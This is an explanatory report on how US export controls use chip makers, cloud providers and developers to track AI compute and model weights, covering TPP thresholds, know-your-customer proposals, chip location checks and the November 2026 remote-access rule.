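# Tracking AI model weights and large-scale computing through cloud providers and chip suppliers

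## Weights, compute and the firms that handle them

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and few developers own everything this requires. One company designs the chips, another makes them, and others build them into servers, sell them, house them and rent them out by the hour. Governments have turned to these intermediaries, the firms between the maker of a chip or model and its final user, to learn who is training powerful models, on what hardware, and where the finished models go. In the United States, many of the relevant duties come from export control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine what goods, software and technology need government permission to leave the country or to be transferred again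 once abroad. People disagree about how much governments can learn from such duties, and much of the disagreement is about what each firm can see.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, in a very long series of multiplications and additions that produces a prediction of the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights, of which a large model has many billions, until the predictions get better. The developer then saves the weights as one or more files, which hold most of what it paid for in the training run.

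Copying a model's weights file leaves the original in place, so the owner can check the inventory and find nothing missing. When a server is shipped, the inventory is one short, the carrier has a waybill, and a customs officer can open the crate. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission or knowledge, and can train it further, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who uses the model through a website only sends and receives text, and the developer can log the exchange, decline to answer or close the account. The developer can do none of this with a copy in someone else's hands, though the holder still needs chips to run it, and serving a large model to many users takes a lot of them.

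US law has treated weights and chips differently too. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models (those whose developers have not published the weights) to its control list as entry 4E091. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. In November 2026 BIS deleted the weights entry, while advanced chips remain on the list.

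### Two measures of compute

"Compute" can mean the work a job takes or the power of the hardware that does it. The first is a total. It counts the arithmetic operations in a training run from start to finish, in FLOP (floating-point operations), much as an electricity bill counts kilowatt-hours. The second is a rating, like the wattage on an appliance. For this the EAR use total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

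TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally matches the operations per second on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. In effect, TPP is trillions of operations per second times bit length.

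Nvidia rates the large-server version of its H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the chip performs about twice as many operations per second, so its TPP is nearly the same. When bit lengths give different results, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as large for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but the formula doesn't use it. BIS sets its main threshold for data-centre chips at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of one H100. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is also covered if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon, a test that catches small chips with high performance for their size.

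Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips. A common server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,592. The US rule on renting chips remotely, in force since 19 November 2026, sets a threshold of 12 million, which works out to 758 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750.

Unlike a FLOP total, TPP does not depend on how long the chips run. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million whether they run for an afternoon or a year. At full theoretical speed they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days and twice that in sixty, though real training runs reach only a fraction of that speed. A hardware seller can therefore state a shipment's TPP exactly without knowing how many FLOP it will be used to perform. TPP also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between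 chips, both of which matter a great deal in training.

### One chip, seven firms

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packager, or the foundry itself, then joins the finished piece of silicon (the die) to its memory in one sealed unit. Nvidia knows exactly what each chip can do, its serial number and which firm first bought it, but after a resale or two it may well not know who owns the chip.

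A foundry may know little about the chip it is making, which matters mainly when the designer is unfamiliar rather than an established company like Nvidia. BIS explained why in its January 2025 rule. Contracts can bar a foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and even engineers who have the file may struggle to determine the chip's performance. A customer can also order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then have a packager elsewhere build it into a larger product. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, but then found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled performance level.

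Even firms that handled the chips could not be relied on to check a customer's description of them, so BIS moved to things a foundry can measure. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the transistor density of that process by the area of the die. Under the 2025 rule, foundries and packagers had to presume that any logic chip made on an advanced process was a controlled data-centre chip. They could overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS had approved or authorised attested to lower performance, or if the foundry or an approved packager attested that the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS has since closed two of these routes to designers from a list of countries that includes China, and those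 designers now generally need approval or authorisation.

The H100 goes from the packager to a server maker, which normally records the serial numbers of the chips in each machine, the invoice and the delivery address. The server maker may hear about the machine again if something breaks, but it doesn't know who will log in. Often a distributor then buys and resells the server. The distributor has its own invoice, a shipping address and whatever the buyer declared about the final user, but it has little way of telling whether the buyer kept the server after it shipped. False descriptions are most useful in this part of the chain, and BIS reports persistent efforts by Chinese and other entities to get around its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

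The server then goes into a data centre. If the operator only rents out space, power and cooling (colocation), it knows the tenant's name, which racks the tenant occupies, who entered the building and how much electricity the racks draw. It normally has no reason to read the serial numbers inside a tenant's machines, and it cannot see the software. A cloud provider, which may itself be a tenant, rents its servers' computing power to customers over a network. It can see the customer's account and payment details, how many chips the customer reserved and for how long, and how much data went in and out. When the customer rents raw computing power and brings its own software, the provider does not normally look at the data, the code or the model being trained.

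Only the end customer knows all of that, including where the weights will go afterwards, and the customer named on the contract may be a front or a reseller. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask separately who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

To trace a training run to a particular chip, an investigator would have to match the run to an account, the account to a server, and the server to a serial number and a sale, often using records from firms in several countries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each design chips, run data centres and rent out computing power, so much of the matching could happen inside one company. Tracing would be much harder for a small cloud company with second-hand servers in a rented hall.

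### The vocabulary of export control

The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's *Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. CustomsMobile's *Reexport*, which reproduces the regulation, defines a reexport as sending an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Flying an H100 from California to Singapore is an export, trucking it on to Malaysia is a reexport, and then selling it to another company in Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster point out that under the November 2026 rule a new use for an installed chip can require permission, even if the chip doesn't move.

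An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. An applicant who wants to export AI chips must attach a purchase order and state the total TPP, according to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. Exports that need a licence can still be approved, so how BIS reviews applications matters as much as the requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau.

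Many licence requirements apply only if a party has "knowledge" of a restricted use or user, which the law defines more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition, which Export Law Blog quotes, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, so an intermediary that chooses not to ask is taking a legal risk. BIS has begun to apply the full breadth of this definition. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China, in which the BIS settlement depended on what the company had reason to know.

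BIS considers where a buyer is headquartered as well as its address. Its chip controls cover companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also cover companies whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of the ownership chain, is headquartered there, so they treat a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese. The test is somewhat unclear. In October 2023 BIS was still asking the public how to define "headquartered", as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) notes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the latest rule as making exporters consider who controls a company as well as who owns it.

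The Entity List is BIS's register of organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. It identifies them by name, so a listed company can get around the restrictions by setting up a new company. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates in which listed entities hold at least 50 percent, then suspended the extension for a year. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the scheduled date for its return.

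### Four kinds of duty

Politicians and companies tend to use "know-your-customer rules" as a single term for requirements that a firm verify who its customer is, keep records, report to the government, or obtain a licence. Each requirement gives the government different information. The January 2025 foundry rule contains all four.

The first step is to verify the customer. A foundry dealing with a designer that BIS has authorised but not yet formally approved must complete a BIS questionnaire. It covers whether the company is genuine, whether it appears on the government's screening lists, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Any unresolved concern is a red flag that the foundry must investigate before going ahead. The check alone gives the government no information, because the answers stay with the firm. If the firm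 must also keep records, an investigator who already suspects something can ask for the answers later.

Reporting gives the government information even when no one suspects wrongdoing. Every quarter the foundry must give BIS the designer's name and address, the completed questionnaire, and the products and quantities sold. These reports arrive after the sale, so officials can refuse a sale in advance only if it requires a licence.

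BIS sometimes accepts a report in place of a licence. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the classification, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. It does not include serial numbers. A stock code identifies only a type of product, so an official who had a report of 500 H100s delivered to Malaysia and later found an H100 in Shenzhen could not tell from the report whether it was one of the 500.

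## Four views on what intermediaries should report

Some people want to track each chip to make up for the serial numbers missing from BIS's export reports. Others care more about who is using the chips and want cloud providers to report on their customers. A third group would put the main duties on the developers whose model weights are worth stealing. Many chip and cloud companies have argued for requiring as little of intermediaries as possible. Many people hold more than one of these views. For example, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has backed one bill on tracking chips and another on renting them.

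### The cloud provider as checkpoint

Few companies rent out enough connected chips to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. A cloud provider can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a chip seller has little control over a chip once it has shipped. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) use these two facts to argue for a scheme modelled on the rules for banks.

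Egan and Heim's scheme starts with a threshold in total operations. They suggested initially setting it near the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so that only a handful of projects would reach it. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they already have the figures they need. An H100 chip at its full theoretical 16-bit speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, for illustration, a customer with 4,000 H100s running at that speed would reach it in about 29 days. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent, which would come around day 15 and day 23. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the identity checks, the provider would end its access.

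Real chips run well below full speed, so this way of counting overstates the computing used in any single run. Developers also refine models through repeated attempts, and Egan and Heim note that a project's total computing can be two to four times that of the training run itself. Neither problem matters much if, as they expected, nearly every customer falls far below or far above the threshold. The US remote-access rule avoids both problems because its threshold is set in aggregate TPP, which a provider knows on the first day.

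A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its identity, much as it would to open a business bank account. For this, Egan and Heim list its registration papers, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into any plans to sublet it. It would then watch for changes, such as a larger contract or a pattern of use that looked like training when the customer had said it would only run finished models.

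Most of this information would stay in the provider's files. Egan and Heim wanted providers to report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile that the government would define. The profile could include a place on the Entity List, unexplained funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, or large data flows to or from such a country. A request for far more computing than the leading models of the day had needed could also count, whatever the customer's nationality. It would warn officials that someone, quite possibly an American company, was attempting a big jump in capability.

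As the last step of their scheme, Egan and Heim asked the Commerce Department to bar providers from supplying above-threshold computing to Entity List companies without a licence. They also wanted regulators to be able to suspend any customer that broke the rules. But they opposed a general ban on Chinese customers. Nobody can recall a chip from China, and its owner can combine it with others, whereas a provider can cut off rented computing. They feared a ban would take business from American providers and lead China to concentrate on its own chips. They thought it would be better to learn how Chinese customers used the cloud and restrict them further if the risks justified it.

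Bank reporting also ran into problems. When US law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting their deposits to stay under the limit. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several providers. Detecting this would require the providers to share customer information, which antitrust law may restrict. Banks also complied poorly with the law for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

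*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider role for providers, who would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers told them and enforce rules by limiting service. These duties would cover both American and foreign customers, and would also apply to technology companies that trained models in their own data centres. If a developer said it was training several small models, each too small to report, the provider would compare that account with the chips and hours used and flag any mismatch. Before a run large enough to report, the provider could ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

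| Task for the provider | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Keep records of customers and their usage | Highly feasible; providers already do it |
| Verify the identity of large customers | Likely feasible with a rigorous process |
| Recognise large-scale training, or large-scale use of a finished model | Likely feasible |
| Estimate the operations a job has used | Feasible |
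| Check a customer's code or training data | Not possible without looking at them directly |
| Cut off an account | Highly feasible |
| Cut off one particular model | Not possible without looking at code or data |
| Protect models from theft | Feasible against opportunists, but not against persistent experts with large resources |

Providers would still have to develop some of the techniques for recognising training. Neither scheme became law in full. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for one part, reports on foreign customers who train highly capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

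By 2026 much of the political effort had gone into the narrower aim of keeping Chinese companies from renting American chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House early that year, would extend BIS's authority to remote access. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) quotes Mike Lawler, the bill's House sponsor, calling cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. On 20 February Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network urged the Senate to pass the bill. Their main example was Tencent, which is barred from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips but had secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider, without breaking any rule.

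The supporters differ on how far to go. The letter's signatories called the bill measured because it would give BIS authority without itself restricting anything. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from the foreign-policy advocacy group FDD Action, calls for prohibiting such remote access and for customer checks. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) want the bill to cover the relevant cloud services but not low-risk software.

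Tencent's deal was in the newspapers, so a reporting duty would have added little. The government lacked a law in that case. The case of Shenzhen University is a better argument for reporting. The university, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. This became public only when Reuters journalists reviewed Chinese procurement documents. A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the case in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026). The fellow concedes that providers probably know something about their large customers already, but no binding rule makes them verify it or pass it on.

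### Keeping track of the chips

A customer can lie about its owners and plans, and a provider may have no good way to check. Chips are harder to disguise because each one can be identified individually and can only be in one place at a time. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way to confirm their location.

Researchers were already working on the method in 2024, when Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS proposed timing a chip's replies to servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server. That year Aarne also wrote a CNAS report with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, *Secure, Governable Chips*, on building security functions into the hardware. Fist also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, so he evidently saw no conflict between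 monitoring chips and monitoring customers.

Nvidia's experience has helped the case for tracking. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* describes how senators asked him about that remark at a hearing on 3 December 2026. By then he accepted that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". More paperwork at the first sale will do little to prevent smuggling that far down the supply chain.

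Inspections don't always work either. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, on a no-sale list in June 2025, after Nvidia met obstruction when it tried to inspect some shipments. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. A check that runs on the chip itself doesn't depend on inspectors being let in, but the owner has to leave it running.

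A chip's location does not show who is using it. The 15,000 chips that Tencent rents could be exactly where Datasection said they would be, and a location check would find nothing wrong. In his opening statement at the December hearing, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed smuggling and remote access as separate ways around the controls (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

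### Guarding the weights

One view is that the most useful duties belong to the developer, which should protect the weights, log every copy and tell the government about a theft. A thief needs far fewer chips to run a copied model than the developer needed to train it, so his cloud use may never come near a threshold meant for training. The provider whose servers hold the original is also poorly placed to guard it, since Heim and colleagues thought a provider could not identify a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. The developer knows which files matter and who can open them.

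*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights and defines five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand priority operations by the most capable states. Much of the advice is for developers, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and preparing for attacks by insiders. The report is about security, so concluding from it that reporting duties should fall on developers instead of their suppliers would require further argument.

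That step is difficult for a developer that rents its computing. The provider controls the buildings, the hardware and much of the network, while the developer controls its own staff and their permissions. Heim and colleagues considered the two sets of precautions complementary, and warned that the provider's precautions could fail if the developer neglected its own.

BIS has dropped its control on advanced weights, but in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* (2026) interprets this restriction as a sign that export controls are spreading from chips to AI systems. Such a restriction depends on the developer, because it decides who may use its model.

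Guarding weights protects models whose owners want to keep them secret. It would not reveal a Chinese company training its own model on rented chips, which is what the backers of the Remote Access Security Act most want to prevent. It also doesn't help once a developer has published its weights.

### The case for asking less

The commercial objection is that foreign buyers have alternatives, or soon will. In December 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump and Republican senators to allow sales to China. He told reporters that he supported export controls but argued that restrictions had not slowed China's progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He also said restrictions would only benefit Chinese firms such as Huawei. Nvidia and its rival AMD warned that tighter controls could speed up China's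 effort to build its own chip industry, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, replied that Huang was not an objective source on the subject.

David Sacks made a similar case as the White House's adviser on AI. In June 2025 he played down the risk of smuggling, arguing that AI servers come in racks weighing about two tons, which an inspector can simply count. He worried more that heavy regulation would lose the market to China. Counting racks is cheap and barely intrudes on customers, but it works only if the inspector can get in, which Nvidia could not always do with Megaspeed.

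Cloud companies also have a grievance. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* points out that for nearly twenty years they have based their compliance on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. Tan thinks some restriction on cloud access will eventually be necessary if Washington keeps to its present course, but also sets out the objections. BIS is already stretched by hardware controls, so providers would have to do most of the vetting of users. That would raise their costs, and data centres in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the trouble. Tan notes that a rapid switch is unlikely for now because Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of chips to export.

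Tan also raises the risk of retaliation. China responded to the 2025 extension of the Entity List to affiliates by restricting rare earth exports, and both governments later backed down. He also suggests that a ban could deprive American intelligence agencies of a source, because US law lets them collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This argument seems the weaker of the two, since Tan himself thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries because the US government can see less there.

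Even the size of the problem is disputed. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan thinks that is enough to adapt a frontier model but far too little to train a new one. By Nvidia's specifications, though, those chips have roughly seven times the aggregate TPP at which the US remote-access rule now applies. Either the rule covers a lot of harmless business, or smaller clusters matter more than Tan thinks.

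Supporters of customer checks also take the privacy objection seriously. Egan and Heim expected a strong industry backlash against any rule that exposed customers' data, so they limited their scheme to billing records and general patterns of use. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that governments might misuse reporting powers or overreach with them. The CNAS fellow answers critics who fear surveillance by saying that the government would learn who the customers are but nothing about the content of their work, much as it does with banks. That is a fair answer for identity checks, although the identity file in Egan and Heim's scheme would include owners' home addresses and dates of birth. It is less convincing once providers must also classify what their customers are running.

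Tracking chips can also put off buyers. After American politicians began calling for location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia strongly denied that they did.

### Nvidia changes its position

Nvidia had been the best-known opponent of tighter rules. In December 2025 Congress prepared to drop limits on overseas chip sales from the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg called a win for the company's lobbying. On 30 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, Nvidia announced a policy close to the opposite of its earlier position.

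Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming chips' identity and location, so that BIS could audit them. It would also apply the new remote-access rule worldwide, and it supported efforts in Congress to write that rule into law, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* calls this a major policy shift for Huang.

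Huang was under great pressure. He had resigned earlier in November after revelations of an affair with a Megaspeed executive, and the board had reinstated him on the 23rd. The announcement came the day before his first session with congressional investigators. His own explanation, quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), was that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics".

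The new policy has gaps. Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of those Nvidia has sold, and the company has not said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to install it, as TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes. Besides location, the software collects power draw, temperature and how heavily each chip is used, according to Converge Digest, although Nvidia has published the code of the part that runs on customers' machines so that operators can see what it collects. Nvidia left it to Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern" and how many, the subject on which Huang had lobbied hardest.

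If foreign neoclouds install the software and keep buying from Nvidia, it will be harder to argue that tracking drives customers to Huawei.

### The facts in dispute

Evidence will not settle how much lost trade or privacy a government should accept for the sake of security. But people on every side also rely on claims about law and technology that could turn out to be wrong:

- Does US export law reach a Chinese company that rents chips in a third country and never takes possession of them? Without that reach, providers abroad have little reason to check anyone on Washington's behalf.
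- Can a provider get past a shell company or a reseller to the real customer? The cloud proposals need it to, at least for large contracts.
- Can a provider recognise a training run from billing and usage data, even when the customer has split the work up or is hiding it? If it has to read the customer's code, the privacy objection becomes much stronger.
- Can anyone establish where a chip is when its owner would rather they didn't? A check that works only for honest owners will miss the smuggled chips.
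- Would the developer, the provider or anybody else notice a copy of the weights leaving? Developers are a better place for the duty only if they would.
- How much important training and use of models takes place on hardware the user controls, with no provider to report it? The more there is, the less governments can learn from the cloud.
- Do officials act on the reports they receive, and do buyers really leave for Chinese suppliers when the paperwork grows? The case for narrow duties is strongest if the reports go unread and the buyers do leave.

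## Whether export controls reach rented computing power

Cloud companies have long held, based on BIS's advice, that selling computing power is not an export. The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and a company in Shenzhen that rents a server in Malaysia receives none of these. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the company sends data to them and gets results back. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

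This advice became a problem for the US government once BIS began restricting advanced chips in 2022. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but they apparently could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than their economies' size would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but a Chinese company that could rent the same chips openly didn't need to smuggle them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

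### Working through chips that BIS already controlled

BIS first tried to influence remote use by controlling the hardware. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November 2023, restricted advanced chips going anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The control covered purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it didn't mention renting.

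In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance on training models for Chinese companies. The guidance relied on older controls covering weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. An exporter could need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model was meant for one of those purposes. Under the same conditions, a provider that already had the chips could need a licence, as could Americans who helped with the work. The guidance did not cover a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot, so a company training a military model had an incentive to describe it as one.

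The licence conditions of January 2026 went further, but only for chips going to China and Macau themselves. BIS had decided to consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for the same product, and a laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. BIS also attached conditions on who may use the chips over a network:

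- The applicant must list the intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- The data centre must describe how it checks its customers, and it may not give remote access to military users, Entity List companies and certain other barred parties.
- If the data centre rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
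- They also may not give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

Here BIS avoids the question of whether renting is an export, because the shipment to China needs a licence in any case and BIS can refuse the licence unless the buyer accepts limits on renting. The conditions also give BIS a list of users before the chips leave the country, which it had lacked. But the list covers only the users the data centre expects when it applies. Someone who becomes a customer a year later won't be on it, although the data centre must still screen that customer and the limits on passing on weights still apply.

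BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. None would concern a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia or Japan, because the conditions apply only to exports from the United States to China and Macau.

### Section 744.24

The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers those rentals, but it too works by controlling the chips. It added section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, to some data centres. The requirement applies if the person supplying the chips knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Group D:5. The data centre itself can be in any foreign country.

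In its documents on the rule, BIS uses "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else uses "AI". In its announcement, BIS (2026) uses "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" to mean the same classes of chip it already controlled, so whether the rule applies does not depend on whether a model is superhuman.

National Law Review calculated how much hardware it takes to pass 12 million TPP. Its figure for the H100 is 15,832 TPP, slightly higher than the 15,824 you get by rounding the datasheet speed.

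| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold by earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and BIS's guidance of May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. By comparison, 95 servers with eight H100s each are enough to pass the new threshold, and they draw about one megawatt before cooling. Four racks of B300s, which would fit in a small room, would also pass it. Because the threshold is fixed and chips keep getting faster, it will cover smaller and smaller clusters unless BIS raises it.

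The threshold applies to all the computing a data centre provides to the companies covered. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese customers renting 400 H100s each would put their provider over it. A provider also cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight describes these as separate sites networked, physically or digitally, to operate as a single pool. A customer with 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore, all working on one job, has access to 15.8 million TPP.

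The words "to or for" extend the control to customers that aren't Chinese. According to the rule's preamble, a licence may be needed if the exporter has reason to know that such a customer is training models for a company from a D:5 country, helping it train them, or providing models to it. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand and trains a model under contract for a company in Shanghai. The computing is for the Shanghai company, even though no Chinese company logs in to the servers. It is less clear whether the control applies if the start-up trains the model for its own purposes and later sells it to fifty companies, including the one in Shanghai. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets the rule as covering remote access used to train or supply models that companies from D:5 countries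 receive, which could include that sale. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access".

A foreign-made product is normally not subject to the EAR if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value, but section 744.24 has no such allowance for foreign-made servers that contain covered chips.

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, and no licence exceptions apply. Case-by-case review is more lenient than its policy on selling chips to Chinese companies abroad, for which the January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial. BIS would start from a refusal if a Chinese company wanted to own 1,000 H100s in Japan, but would consider the merits if a Japanese provider wanted to rent it 1,000 of the provider's 10,000. Section 744.24 therefore leaves BIS to decide about each large provider that serves Chinese companies, rather than banning those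 companies from renting chips. How restrictive it is will depend on those decisions.

### When the use changes after delivery

Section 744.24 still applies after the day of sale, since it would otherwise be easy to get around. If a data centre in Norway bought 2,000 H100s for Norwegian customers and six months later rented 800 of them to a company in Beijing, BIS would treat the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator would need permission. If the original sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer about this at the outset.

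The rule also covers rentals that began before it took effect. Jones Day reports that companies already providing more than 12 million TPP to the customers covered must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the deadline is 17 February 2027. If the 15,000 Blackwell chips in Datasection's arrangement with Tencent are B200s, they amount to 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. BIS could interrupt the business of a provider in that position by refusing the licence or by not deciding before the deadline. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to make any changes before the deadline.

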